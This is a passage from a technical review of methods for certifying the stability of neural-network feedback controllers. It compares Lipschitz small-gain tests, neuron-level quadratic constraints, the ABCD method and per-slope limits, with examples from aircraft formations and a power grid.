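Suppose one knows that the slope of the policy always lies in [−k, 0] and that the policy outputs zero at zero. The action then never has the same sign as the state, so xu ≤ 0 and

d(x²)/dt = −2x² + 2xu ≤ −2x².

With u = −kx, the state decays at least as fast as e⁻ᵗ for every positive k. This covers u = −10x and u = −1,000x but not u = +10x, where k is negative.

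In the language of quadratic constraints, the difference comes down to one term. Jin and Lavaei give the constraint for a scalar block whose output w always lies between αy and βy:

−2αβ·y² + 2(α + β)·yw − 2w² ≥ 0.

Setting α = −L and β = L turns this into 2L²y² − 2w² ≥ 0, the plain gain bound. The product yw is the only term that changes when the output changes sign. It drops out exactly when the two limits are symmetric about zero, which they always are for a Lipschitz bound.

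The multiplier method from the toy plant gives both answers. With the Lipschitz constraint, one adds λ(L²x² − u²) to the rate of change of x²:

−2x² + 2xu + λ(L²x² − u²).

This is negative for all non-zero x and u only if λ(2 − λL²) > 1. The left-hand side is largest at λ = 1/L², where the condition becomes L < 1, the small-gain limit again. With the slope limits, one adds λ(−kxu − u²) and chooses λ = 2/k:

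−2x² + 2xu + (2/k)(−kxu − u²) = −2x² − (2/k)u².

The product xu has cancelled, and what remains is negative for every k.

Control engineers have long used a version of this argument called passivity. A block is passive if the integral of its input times its output is never negative, which for a mechanical system means that it never delivers more energy than it has received. A policy with slopes in [−k, 0] is passive once its sign is reversed, and the loop is stable however large k is, because the plant dissipates energy. Khong and van der Schaft show a converse: if a stable linear plant is to form a stable loop with every passive block, it must itself dissipate energy in proportion to the energy of its output. Their motivation is a robot that touches objects known only to be passive. *Unified Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Robust Stability* (2018) covers the small-gain test,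 passivity and related tests with a single theorem, and shows that several classical sufficient conditions are also necessary. Each of these tests is therefore exact for some set of blocks, so an engineer who wants to accept more policies needs a description that fits those policies more closely.

The sign makes u = −kx safe for every k only if the policy reacts instantly. If the policy reads the state every T seconds and holds its action in between, the state is multiplied by e⁻ᵀ − k(1 − e⁻ᵀ) in each period. For large k this factor is below −1, so the state grows in magnitude. At 0.02 seconds, the sampling time of the pendulum policy of Yin and colleagues, the limit is k ≈ 100. The policy u = −10x is therefore still safe, although the small-gain limit is still 1.

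With several states and actions, it is also not enough for each action to oppose its own state. Stoorvogel and colleagues give an example that corresponds to this plant:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u₁ + b·u₂
dx₂/dt = −x₂ + u₂.

The policy u₁ = −x₁, u₂ = −x₂ keeps the loop stable for any b. Adding (5/b)·x₁ to u₂ makes the loop unstable, and for b = 100 that is an extra slope of only 0.05. The small-gain test requires L below about 0.01 for this plant. This strict limit is justified because the policy u₁ = 0, u₂ = 0.01x₁ already stops x₁ from decaying. The slopes that need tight limits are the ones that connect one state to the other's action.

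### One constraint for every neuron

A stability proof can include the whole network instead of summarising the policy by slope limits. Yin and colleagues separate the activation functions from the plant and the weights, which together form a linear system. They write their matrix inequality in terms of the plant's state and every neuron's output, so the next state and each neuron's input are linear combinations of these variables. As in LipSDP, each neuron contributes one quadratic constraint with its own multiplier, but the computer searches for the multipliers and the Lyapunov function together.

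The outcome can be very different. Build u = −10x from two ReLU neurons:

u = −10a + 10b, where a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x).

This is −10 times the network for x from earlier, so LipSDP returns a bound of 20 instead of the true 10, and the small-gain test fails by a factor of 20. Now use the constraints on the neurons, a(x − a) ≥ 0 and b(−x − b) ≥ 0, directly in the stability proof, each with a multiplier of 20:

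2x(−x − 10a + 10b) + 20a(x − a) + 20b(−x − b) = −2x² − 20a² − 20b².

The right-hand side is negative, so the loop is stable. The same proof works if both 10s in the policy are replaced by any positive k and the multipliers by 2k. It succeeds because a positive x switches on neuron a, which pushes x down. The plant's term −20xa represents this effect and cancels the +20ax from the constraint. LipSDP uses constraints of the same form, but it computes the size of the output before the plant enters the calculation, so it loses the direction of the push.

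The certified decay rate is still conservative. The two constraints also allow a = b = 0 at any x, as if both neurons were off, and the plant then decays at its natural rate, e⁻ᵗ. No choice of multipliers can therefore prove faster decay than this, although the real loop decays as e⁻¹¹ᵗ.

Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, give recent versions of such certificates for discrete and continuous time, with the decay rate included in the condition. Their controllers may contain loops between neurons, so the neuron outputs are the solution of an equation. Ordinary layered networks are the special case without loops. They also derive a Lipschitz bound for these controllers from the absolute values of all the weights, and for the two-neuron policy it is again 20. The search for a stability certificate is convex only when the controller's weights are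 fixed, so they train the controller first, then search for a certificate, and retrain if the search fails.

Keeping every neuron in the analysis makes the matrix larger. This is manageable for the pendulum policy of Yin and colleagues, which has 64 neurons, but a network with 100 layers of 50 neurons adds 5,000 rows. Describing the neurons more precisely enlarges the problem further. Yin and colleagues can add constraints that relate each neuron's output at one time step to its output at the next, but every neuron then adds a state to the Lyapunov function. For a plant with two states and a policy with 64 neurons, the number of unknowns in the matrix P would grow from 3 to 2,211.

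### Splitting the proof between plant and network

The policy affects the plant only through its output. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, write the Lyapunov condition for a linear plant using only the policy's input and output, measured from their equilibrium values. Any quadratic inequality between the input and output can therefore connect the analysis of the policy to the analysis of the plant, and a Lipschitz bound is one such inequality.

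Wang and colleagues build on this idea. They allow an uncertain component in the loop, such as an imprecise actuator, and they compare pairs of trajectories, so biases cause no difficulty. Let ξ be the difference between the two trajectories in the signals that feed the network, and w the difference in the network's outputs. The link is

ξᵀY₁ξ + 2ξᵀY₃w + wᵀY₂w ≤ 0,

with three coupling matrices Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ that the computer has to find. One matrix inequality contains the weights and the multipliers of the neurons, and it proves that the network satisfies the link. Another contains the plant, and it proves that any network which satisfies the link gives a stable loop. Wang and colleagues show that the full neuron-by-neuron condition holds if and only if some choice of the three matrices satisfies both inequalities, so the split loses nothing.

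The small-gain test is the special case Y₁ = −I, Y₂ = I/L² and Y₃ = 0. The link then becomes ‖w‖² ≤ L²‖ξ‖², the network's inequality becomes LipSDP, and the plant's inequality becomes the small-gain condition. Setting Y₁ = −I weights every input direction equally, even if the plant is far more sensitive to some of them. Setting Y₃ = 0 removes all products of inputs and outputs, so the constraint no longer captures the sign of the response. A scalar policy with slopes in [−k, 0], for example, satisfies kxu + u² ≤ 0, which does capture the sign and corresponds to Y₁ = 0, Y₂ = 1 and Y₃ = k/2.

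The split alone saves no computing time, because the network's inequality still has a row for every neuron. To shrink it, Wang and colleagues reuse the fast Lipschitz estimators, such as ECLipsE. Their algorithm, ABCD (approximate block coordinate descent), starts with a guess for Y₁. Using that guess, an estimator sets the multipliers of all layers except the last, and a layer-by-layer recursion condenses those layers into a few small matrices. A small semidefinite program then searches for the last layer's multipliers, Y₂, Y₃ and the Lyapunov function. If that search fails, the algorithm holds the network's multipliers, Y₂ and Y₃ fixed, looks for a better Y₁ and starts another round. After at most ten rounds it returns either a certificate or "unknown", which does not mean the loop is unstable.

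The next table compares the size of the main matrix inequality in each method. Here m is the number of signals in ξ, which is 4 in the one-state example that follows.

| Method | Rows | With 100 layers of 50 neurons and m = 4 | What the test retains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every neuron | m + all neurons | 5,004 | Every layer and its links |
| Chordal-DeepSDP | Many small blocks | Number of blocks grows with depth | Every layer and its links |
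| ABCD | m + last two layers | 104 | Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ |
| Small gain | m + last layer | 54 | One Lipschitz bound |

Chordal-DeepSDP splits the large matrix the same way as the chordal method for Lipschitz bounds. For a wide, shallow policy, ABCD saves much less than it does here, because the last two layers may contain about half of all the neurons.

### How much the coupling is worth

Wang and colleagues measured conservatism by the smallest gain that each method could prove. The gain is the worst-case ratio of the difference in a performance output to the difference in the disturbance that caused it, so lower is better. They tested the methods on a one-state plant and a five-state plant, both with an uncertain component, using networks with 50 neurons per layer. For the small-gain test and ABCD, the table shows the result with whichever Lipschitz estimator gave the lowest gain.

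| Plant | Layers | Every neuron | Small gain | ABCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 20 | 6.48 | 7.40 | 6.51 |
| One state | 60 | 6.41 | 7.14 | 6.46 |
| One state | 100 | out of memory | 7.35 | 6.49 |
| One state | 5,000 | out of memory | 7.61 | 6.92 |
| Five states | 20 | 7.76 | 9.82 | 7.91 |
| Five states | 60 | 7.68 | 9.20 | 7.75 |
| Five states | 100 | out of memory | 9.72 | 7.98 |
| Five states | 5,000 | out of memory | 10.29 | 7.72 |

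At 20 layers, the small-gain result is 14% above the every-neuron result for the one-state plant and 27% above it for the five-state plant. ABCD is within 2% of the every-neuron result for both plants. Chordal-DeepSDP matched the every-neuron program's gains up to 60 layers, but both ran out of memory from 80 layers onward on a laptop with 16 GB.

The third example is closer to a real control problem. A 12 kg spacecraft must dock with another, and a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons adds a correction to the thrust from a standard linear controller. Each thruster's strength may be off by 5%. The program with every neuron gave a bound of 1.15 on the gain from thrust disturbances to the spacecraft's relative position and velocity. ABCD gave 1.23 and the small-gain test 1.79, both with EP-LipSDP, the most accurate of the estimators.

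The choice of estimator mattered less in this example than the coupling matrices. Even with its worst estimator, ABCD proved a gain of 1.48, better than the small-gain test's result with its best estimator. The same was true of the five-state plant at most depths, but not of the one-state plant. At 20 layers, ABCD's results for the one-state plant ranged from 6.51 to 8.60 depending on the estimator, so a poor Lipschitz estimate could worsen the result by more than the coupling matrices improved it.

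All these numbers are upper bounds. Wang and colleagues report no lower bounds, so the true gains may be well below even the every-neuron results. The small-gain test also passed every loop in these experiments, though with a looser guarantee. The experiments therefore don't show how often ABCD would certify a safe policy that the small-gain test rejects, such as u = −10x.

Wang and colleagues plotted run times for networks of 20 to 120 layers with 20 neurons each. ABCD took about as long as the small-gain test with the same kind of estimator. ABCD usually needed only a few rounds, and sometimes one. The plotted times cover a single check at the final gain and exclude the search, which lowered the gain in steps of 0.01. At 5,000 layers, the estimator becomes the bottleneck. EP-LipSDP ran out of memory and ECLipsE took more than an hour, so the results at that depth come from the variants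 of ECLipsE-Fast that need less computation.

A certificate about pairs of trajectories guarantees that any two trajectories approach each other, but not that they settle at a point. Wang and colleagues construct a loop in which the next state is 0.7x + b at even steps and 0.6x + b at odd steps, where b is a constant output from the network. Their condition holds and all trajectories converge to one another, but with b = 1 they approach a cycle that alternates between about 2.76 and 2.93. If at least one trajectory converges to a point, for instance because the loop has an equilibrium, then all of them converge to that point.

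## Separate slope limits for each input and output

A policy that takes n observations and returns m actions has mn slopes, one for each entry of its Jacobian. A Lipschitz bound limits only how much these slopes together can amplify a change in the input. In 2018, Jin and Lavaei proposed giving each slope its own lower and upper limit. These limits preserve the sign of each response, which the small-gain test ignored for the plant dx/dt = −x + u. When a policy has several inputs and outputs, they also preserve non-homogeneity (different input-output pairs have different slope ranges) and sparsity (some outputs don't depend on some inputs). Sparsity is common in decentralized control, where each aircraft or generator has measurements from only part of the system.

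### What one constant leaves out

Jin and Lavaei illustrate both properties with the function

f(x₁, x₂) = (tanh(0.5x₁) − a·x₁, sin x₂),

where a is unknown but lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The slope of tanh(0.5x₁) is 0.5 at zero and falls towards 0 far away, and the term with a shifts it by at most 0.1 in either direction. The first output therefore has a slope in [−0.1, 0.6] with respect to x₁. The slope of the second output with respect to x₂ is cos x₂, which lies in [−1, 1]. The two cross-slopes are zero, so the norm of the Jacobian is the larger of the two remaining slopes in absolute value. It reaches 1 at x₂ = 0, and the Lipschitz constant is 1.

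That constant comes entirely from the sine. It would also allow the first output to have a slope of 1 or to depend on x₂. For example, the function (x₂, x₁), which swaps its two inputs, has the same constant.

To see what this costs in a closed loop, use f as the policy for the plant

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u₁ + 10u₂
dx₂/dt = −2x₂ + u₂.

The second state obeys ẋ₂ = −2x₂ + sin x₂, so it shrinks at least as fast as e⁻ᵗ. The first output can at most reduce the decay rate of x₁ from 1 to 0.4, so x₁ also settles once u₂ has died away. The loop is stable, but the small-gain test for this plant requires a Lipschitz constant below about 0.1, because larger constants allow policies such as u₁ = 0, u₂ = 0.2x₁, which makes x₁ grow.

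A proof of stability needs both properties here. Without sparsity, it would have to hold for u₂ = 0.2x₁. Without non-homogeneity, it would have to allow both outputs the range [−1, 1], which includes u₁ = x₁, and that would stop the first state from decaying.

### One term for each pair

An output that depends on two inputs is usually not zero when one of them is, so no single input can bound it. Jin and Lavaei therefore split each output change into one term per input. Take two observations that differ by Δ, with entries Δ₁ to Δₙ. On the straight line between them, the slope of output i with respect to input j varies, but it stays between its limits αᵢⱼ and βᵢⱼ. Its average along the line, δᵢⱼ, must lie between the same limits. The change in output i is then the sum of the terms

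qᵢⱼ = δᵢⱼ · Δⱼ

over all inputs j. Each term lies between αᵢⱼΔⱼ and βᵢⱼΔⱼ, so the following product is never negative:

(qᵢⱼ − αᵢⱼΔⱼ)(βᵢⱼΔⱼ − qᵢⱼ) ≥ 0.

Their Lemma 3.2 multiplies each of these inequalities by a number λᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and adds them up. The sum is a quadratic constraint on the policy for every choice of multipliers. For f, the two pairs with non-zero slopes give

0.06Δ₁² + 0.5Δ₁q₁₁ − q₁₁² ≥ 0 and Δ₂² − q₂₂² ≥ 0.

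For the cross-slopes, both limits are zero, so the inequality becomes −q² ≥ 0 and q must be zero. The lemma also holds for ReLU policies if the limits also cover the generalized derivatives at the kinks.

The paper states the lemma for any open region of inputs, but the lemma requires a convex region, as does the Jacobian formula for the Lipschitz constant. For example, a function that equals 0 on one interval and 5 on a separate interval has zero slope on both, but its output changes by 5 between them.

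The printed lemma also contains a sign error. In its matrix, the terms that multiply Δ by q contain −c, where c is the centre of the interval, but they should contain +c, as they do in the proof. The error reflects every interval about zero, so a program that used the printed matrix would test [−10, 0] when given the range [0, 10]. On the plant dx/dt = −x + u, it would then certify the unstable policy u = +10x. Intervals that are symmetric about zero are unaffected because c = 0.

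### The stability condition

Let the plant be dx/dt = Ax + Bu, with u = π(x) + e and a policy that outputs zero at zero. Comparing each state with the equilibrium gives Δ = x. The computer looks for a matrix P with no negative eigenvalues, multipliers λᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and a number γ > 0 that satisfy

2xᵀP(Ax + Bw + Be) + Σ λᵢⱼ(qᵢⱼ − αᵢⱼxⱼ)(βᵢⱼxⱼ − qᵢⱼ) + ‖x‖²/γ − γ‖e‖² < 0

for all x, q and e that are not all zero. Here w is the policy's action, whose entries are wᵢ = qᵢ₁ + … + qᵢₙ. The first term is the rate of change of xᵀPx, and the sum is never negative for a policy within the limits. Integrating from rest shows that the L2 gain from the disturbance e to the state is at most γ.

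For fixed γ this is a semidefinite program. Its matrix has n + mn + m rows, however many neurons the policy has. For the pendulum policy of Yin and colleagues, that is five rows. Jin and Lavaei start with a small γ and raise it until the program has a solution. They repeat this for different sets of slope limits, because the limits multiply the unknown λᵢⱼ and searching for both at once would not be convex. The program does not use the network's weights, so a single solution covers every policy within the limits, including one that changes as it learns.

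For the two-state plant above, take the Lyapunov function x₁² + 100x₂². The large weight on x₂ reflects how strongly u₂ pushes the first state. With multipliers of 3 for q₁₁ and 260 for q₂₂, and no disturbance, the rate of change plus the weighted constraints is

−1.82x₁² + 3.5x₁q₁₁ − 3q₁₁² + 20x₁q₂₂ − 140x₂² + 200x₂q₂₂ − 260q₂₂².

The terms with q₁₁ add up to at most 1.03x₁², and those with x₂ to at most 71.5q₂₂². This leaves at most −0.79x₁² + 20x₁q₂₂ − 188.5q₂₂², which is negative unless x₁ and q₂₂ are both zero, because 20² is less than 4 · 0.79 · 188.5 ≈ 596. The slope limits therefore certify a policy whose Lipschitz constant is ten times the small-gain limit.

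### Plants that are unstable on their own

The theorem assumes that the plant is stable without the policy. As with a Lipschitz limit, this assumption is unavoidable if all the slope intervals contain zero, because they then allow a policy that does nothing.

However, the proof never uses this assumption, so the same inequality can certify an unstable plant if the slope intervals exclude zero. Take dx/dt = x + u and a policy with slopes in [−10, −2]. With the Lyapunov function x² and a multiplier of ¼, the sum is

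2x(x + q) + ¼(q + 10x)(−2x − q) = −3x² − xq − ¼q²,

which is negative unless x and q are both zero. A policy with bounded output, such as a motor torque, can't keep its slope below −2 everywhere, so limits like these can only hold in a region around the equilibrium.

Talukder and Kumar (2021), in *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*, handle instability by adding a linear controller Kx to the network. This shifts every slope interval by the matching entry of K. For example, a controller with slopes in [−10, −2] can be written as a linear gain of −6 plus a network with slopes between −4 and 4. Their algorithm increases the network's limit and the size of the region in small steps, adjusting K and then P at each one. It stops when it can no longer find a certificate.

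Talukder and Kumar also criticise an earlier finite-gain method, apparently that of Jin and Lavaei, because it doesn't guarantee stability even without a disturbance. The theorem states only that the gain is finite, but for a linear plant with slope limits that hold everywhere, its certificate also proves stability. Setting e = 0 in the inequality shows that xᵀPx falls at a rate of at least ‖x‖²/γ, so every trajectory converges to the equilibrium. The criticism is stronger when the limits hold only in a region, because Jin and Lavaei don't prove that the state stays there. Talukder and Kumar prove this for their own method by finding an ellipsoid inside a given safe region and showing that every trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid stays in it.

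### A partial converse

If the semidefinite program has no solution, either some policy within the limits is unsafe or the test is too weak. To find out how conservative the test is, Jin and Lavaei define a surrogate system in which every qᵢⱼ comes from its own independent block. The only requirement on a block is that its output lies between αᵢⱼxⱼ and βᵢⱼxⱼ. Every policy within the slope limits can be written as a set of such blocks, so if the loop is stable for all possible blocks, it is stable for all these policies. Jin and Lavaei prove that the semidefinite program has a solution whenever the surrogate is stable for all blocks.

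In the proof, the plant receives a signal q with one unit of energy, and integrating each of the mn constraints over time gives a list of mn numbers. If all of them were zero or more, some set of blocks could keep that signal going without any disturbance, and the loop would not be stable. So for a stable surrogate, no signal produces such a list. The set of all lists is convex, apart from its boundary, because scaling two signals and feeding them in one after the other, with a pause long enough for the first to die away, gives a weighted average of their lists. A flat surface therefore separates the lists from the region where no entry is negative, and the coefficients of that surface are the multipliers λᵢⱼ.

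The earlier example of a weight on a spring, x″ = −x − 0.2x′ + u, shows how much the surrogate differs from a real policy. Suppose the policy's slope lies in [−l, l].

| Source of the force u | Stable for every l below |
|---|---|
| A fixed policy that reads only the position | 1 |
| A memoryless block of size at most l times the position, which may also depend on the velocity | about 0.31 |
| A block with memory, with a gain of at most l | about 0.2 |

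The semidefinite program has a solution only for l up to 0.2. The memoryless block is more dangerous than the fixed policy because it can always push in the direction of motion. When l is above about 0.31, this push adds more energy per swing than friction removes. A policy that is still learning could do the same by switching its slope between l and −l at the worst moments. Part of the gap between 1 and 0.2 therefore arises because the guarantee also covers policies that change.

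The example also shows that the converse fails for memoryless blocks. With l = 0.25, all such blocks are safe, but the program still has no solution. Although Jin and Lavaei introduce the surrogate with memoryless blocks, their proof constructs blocks that have memory and change over time, so the converse applies only to that larger class.

To exclude blocks with memory, a test needs constraints that relate signals at different times. The classical example is the Zames-Falb constraint, which covers scalar functions whose slope is never negative. According to Jin and Lavaei, it extends to several inputs and outputs only if the function is the gradient of a convex function. Few policies qualify, because the Jacobian of such a function is symmetric. In *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026) derive constraints across time for layers of ReLU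 neurons to make stability tests for recurrent networks less conservative. These constraints apply to the neurons, not to the slopes of the policy as a whole.

The surrogate also ignores any link between the slopes. Suppose a policy reads two states but responds only to their sum, u = φ(x₁ + x₂), where the slope of φ lies in [0, k]. Let the plant be

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u
dx₂/dt = −x₂ − u.

The action cancels out of the sum, so the sum decays as e⁻ᵗ under any policy. The action then decays too, and both states settle for every k. But the separate intervals [0, k] also allow u = kx₁, which makes x₁ grow if k is above 1. The intervals leave out the fact that the real policy's two slopes are always equal. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* gives one way to use the network's weights to derive a description that includes this fact.

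### Slope limits compared with a Lipschitz bound

Jin and Lavaei write that their constraint reduces to the ordinary Lipschitz constraint if every interval is [−l, l] and the multipliers are chosen suitably. This is true for one input and one output but not in general. With one output and two inputs, equal multipliers give

q₁² + q₂² ≤ l²(Δ₁² + Δ₂²),

whereas the Lipschitz constraint is

(q₁ + q₂)² ≤ l²(Δ₁² + Δ₂²).

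The policy u = l(x₁ + x₂) satisfies a slope limit of l for each input, but its Lipschitz constant is larger than l. If both inputs rise by 1, the input vector moves by √2 and the output by 2l, so the Lipschitz constant is l√2. Other multipliers cannot prove a Lipschitz bound of l from the slope limits alone, because this policy satisfies those limits. With n inputs and m outputs, the constant can reach l√(mn), which is almost 7l for 12 observations and 4 actions.

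The error doesn't make certificates unsafe, because every policy with Lipschitz constant l has all its slopes in [−l, l]. But turning a Lipschitz bound into equal slope intervals can make a test much stricter. For n separate states with dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + uᵢ, where every action may depend on every state, the small-gain test passes all policies with L < 1. A test that uses only the slope intervals [−l, l] must require l < 1/n, because a policy whose slopes all equal l can multiply the state by nl. With 12 states, the limit on l is therefore 1/12 instead of 1.

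*Robust Optimal Safe and Stability Guaranteeing Reinforcement Learning Control for Quadcopter* (Gu and Kumar, 2024) derives slope intervals of [−L, L] from a Euclidean Lipschitz bound and uses them to certify a quadcopter controller. The original method, by Talukder and Kumar, measured inputs and outputs by their largest absolute entry and multiplied the matching norms of the weight matrices. Gu and Kumar switched to the Euclidean norm and estimated the network's Lipschitz constant with a semidefinite program. They report that this made the method more than 2,400 times less conservative on their example. The improvement comes from the estimate of the constant. The stability condition still uses only the equal slope intervals, and adding the Lipschitz constraint to it might allow a larger L.

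Slope intervals fitted to a particular policy can be tighter than a Lipschitz bound in some directions and looser in others. For example, the policy u = −max(x₁, x₂) has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its slope with respect to each input lies in [−1, 0]. These intervals exclude u = x₁, which the Lipschitz bound allows, but they allow u = −(x₁ + x₂), whose Lipschitz constant of √2 exceeds the bound.

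A test can use both. Each action is a sum of the terms qᵢⱼ, so the Lipschitz constraint

L²‖x‖² − Σᵢ(qᵢ₁ + … + qᵢₙ)² ≥ 0

is also quadratic in x and q. It can enter the semidefinite program with its own multiplier μ ≥ 0, since the framework of Jin and Lavaei allows any number of constraints. The combined test passes whenever one of the two would pass alone, because the solver can set the other's multipliers to zero.

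It can also succeed where both fail. An example is a machine with two separate parts, each with two states and its own copy of the policy −max. Each state follows dx/dt = −x − 0.6u in the first part and dx/dt = −x + 1.5u in the second.

- The slope intervals alone can't certify the first part. They allow u = −(x₁ + x₂), which makes the sum of the two states grow.
- The Lipschitz bound alone can't certify the second part. It allows u to equal one of the states, which then grows as e^(0.5t).

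With both constraints, we can prove that the whole machine is stable. The proof uses the Lipschitz bound for the first part and the signs of the slopes for the second. Its Lyapunov function weights the second part's squared states by 10, with μ = 0.85 and multipliers of 30 on the second part's intervals.

### Finding the intervals

Engineers can set slope limits as a design requirement. Jin and Lavaei suggest that if an action should rise with some observation, an engineer can allow a mostly positive range of slopes with a small negative margin. Engineers have to check a trained network against such limits or compute the limits from its weights.

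For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the slope from an input to an output is the sum, over the neurons that are on, of the input weight times the output weight. The sum of all the positive products is therefore an upper limit on the slope, and the sum of all the negative products is a lower limit. The policy u = −10ReLU(x) + 10ReLU(−x), which equals −10x, has two products of −10, so its interval is [−20, 0]. The lower limit is twice the true slope, but the interval contains no positive slopes. This is enough to prove that the plant dx/dt = −x + u is stable under this policy, whereas LipSDP's bound was not.

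In a wide network with weights of both signs, the positive and negative sums can both be large, so the interval extends far on either side of zero and no longer determines the slope's sign. The interval is narrower if the limits only have to hold in a region. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) first bounds each neuron's input in the region, which narrows the range of that neuron's slope, and then multiplies the resulting interval matrices layer by layer. This improves on an older method that used one slope range for all neurons everywhere. *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction--Diffusion PDEs* (2026) also passes intervals through a network's layers, but uses them to tighten the constraint on each neuron and doesn't combine them into limits for the whole policy.

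Engineers use the same kind of limits for plants. *Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Input-Constrained Control-Affine Nonlinear Systems* (2024) applies them to an observer, an algorithm that estimates states the sensors don't measure. It subtracts the lower limit from each slope of the plant's nonlinear part, so that every interval starts at zero. Talukder and Kumar also bound the plant's nonlinear part with slope intervals, but their formula makes the intervals wider than necessary. It keeps the correct centre but replaces the half-width with the larger of the two limits' absolute values. This turns [−0.1, 0.6] into [−0.35, 0.85], which is still valid but makes the stability condition harder to satisfy.

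## Certified limits in an aircraft formation and a power grid

Jin and Lavaei tested their slope limits on two simulated tasks, a four-aircraft formation and a power grid. In both tasks, several controllers must cooperate while each sees only part of the system, so many of the policy's slopes are zero. For each task, they compared how large a limit they could certify using one global constant, then also using the known zero slopes, and then also using the signs of the slopes.

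### Four aircraft that see only their neighbours

The aircraft have to form a row with a set distance between neighbours. Each one moves sideways by rolling:

z″ = v
θ″ = (sin θ + v)/δ,

where z is the horizontal position, θ the roll angle, v the control input and δ = 0.1 the strength of the coupling between rolling and sideways acceleration. Earlier work on this task replaced sin θ by θ to make the model linear. Jin and Lavaei keep the sine but drop a cosine from the original model.

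An inner feedback loop already stabilises each aircraft's own speed and roll angle, but it does not correct errors in the distances between aircraft. Jin and Lavaei therefore add a linear nominal controller, mainly to stabilise the whole formation. The learned policy adds its own action to this controller's output, and the certified limits apply only to the added action. A different nominal controller would give different limits.

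Each aircraft at an end of the row observes one distance, and each of the two in the middle observes two. The full state has 15 entries: three distances, plus a speed, an angle and an angular velocity for each aircraft. With four actions, the policy's Jacobian has 60 slopes, but only six of them can differ from zero.

The certificate must also account for the sine of the roll angle θ. The difference sin θ − θ has a slope between −1 and 0 as long as θ stays within 90 degrees of level. Jin and Lavaei assume the angle stays in this range, so their certificate doesn't cover an aircraft that rolls further.

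### Generators that share limited information

The second task uses the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard model of the New England power grid with ten generators. A bus is a node where power lines, generators and consumers connect. When supply and demand differ, the generators speed up or slow down and the grid's frequency drifts. With all voltages at their nominal size, generator i follows

mᵢθᵢ″ + dᵢθᵢ′ = pᵢ − Σⱼ bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ),

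where θᵢ is its voltage angle, mᵢ its inertia, dᵢ its damping and bᵢⱼ the strength of its connection to generator j. The action is the mechanical power pᵢ.

The state consists of ten angles and ten frequencies. The generators share these in a star pattern, with one hub exchanging data with each of the others, so most generators have access to only a few of the 20 numbers. Jin and Lavaei again assume that a nominal controller already makes the grid stable, and also that the angles of connected generators differ by at most 60 degrees. Within that range, the nonlinear part of each connection, (θᵢ − θⱼ) − sin(θᵢ − θⱼ), has a slope between 0 and 0.5. They consider this range wide enough to include abnormal operating conditions, but they don't prove that the angles stay within it.

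### The largest certified limits

For each task, Jin and Lavaei solved the semidefinite program with different limits l. The table gives the largest values they could certify.

| Description of the policy | What l limits | Aircraft | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One global Lipschitz constant | The norm of the whole Jacobian | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Sparsity | Each slope that isn't zero, to [−l, l] | 1.2 | 0.6 |
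| Sparsity and one-sided slopes | Each slope that isn't zero, to [−0.1l, l] or [−l, 0.1l] | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The increase from 0.4 to 0.6 is a factor of 1.5, the same as for the aircraft, although the paper describes it as a doubling. Adding the signs raised the limit by a further factor of about 2.1 for the aircraft and 1.8 for the grid.

The paper calls all these numbers Lipschitz constants, although only 0.8 and 0.4 are limits on one. The 1.2 is a limit on each of six slopes. If all six slopes equal 1.2, the policy's Lipschitz constant is about 2.2, because each distance affects the actions of two aircraft and the middle aircraft each respond to two distances. The certificate for 1.2 also covers every policy with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.2 in which each aircraft responds only to its neighbours, because none of the policy's slopes can exceed 1.2. For policies with this structure, the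 improvement is therefore larger than a comparison of 0.8 with 1.2 suggests. But only the certificate for 0.8 covers policies in which every aircraft responds to all 15 entries of the state.

None of the limits marks the point where the aircraft or the grid becomes unstable. Jin and Lavaei didn't search for the least steep policy that destabilises either system, so the experiments don't show how conservative the limits of 2.5 and 1.1 still are.

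### Signs observed during learning

The zeros in the Jacobian are certain, because a network's output can't depend on an input it doesn't receive. The signs are less certain, because Jin and Lavaei inferred them from the policy's slopes recorded during learning. Where a slope had been consistently positive in recent iterations, they set its range to [−0.1l, l]. On the grid, the recorded slopes stayed within [−0.1, 1] or [−1, 0.1] throughout learning. These ranges fall within the ones the certificate allows with l = 1.1, which are [−0.11, 1.1] and [−1.1, 0.11].

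However, the theorem requires the slopes to stay within their ranges at all times and at every observation in the region, and the recorded slopes are only a sample. The next learning step could also change the sign of a slope. The certificates for 2.5 and 1.1 therefore hold only while the engineer enforces the one-sided ranges.

The method that Jin and Lavaei use to enforce a Lipschitz limit l can't set different bounds for positive and negative slopes. Whenever the network's Lipschitz constant exceeds l, they shrink the weights in every layer by a common factor, which keeps every slope between −l and l. Suppose l is 1.1 and a particular slope should stay within [−0.11, 1.1]. If that slope reaches −0.5 while the network's constant is 0.9, the method leaves the weights unchanged because the constant is below the limit.

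For the aircraft, this problem doesn't affect the basic guarantee, because Jin and Lavaei report that the policy stayed within the limit of 1.2 throughout learning, and the certificate for that limit doesn't depend on the signs of the slopes. On the grid, the recorded range extends to 1, well above the 0.6 that they could certify without using the signs. If any slopes did exceed 0.6, the stability proof for that policy depends on the one-sided ranges.

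### Costs and the collapse of unregulated learning

Jin and Lavaei trained the policies with trust region policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. They added penalties to the objective for large changes between successive actions and for steep slopes in the policy.

In three independent runs of the aircraft task, networks with one hidden layer of five neurons learned most efficiently with these penalties. Without the penalties, neither these networks nor a linear policy explored effectively. The penalties therefore helped learning, apart from their role in the stability proof.

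The trained policies had lower costs than the nominal controllers in one typical case for each task:

| Task | Nominal controller | With the learned policy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft formation | 58.3 | 41.0 | 30% |
| Power grid | 50.8 | 23.9 | 53% |

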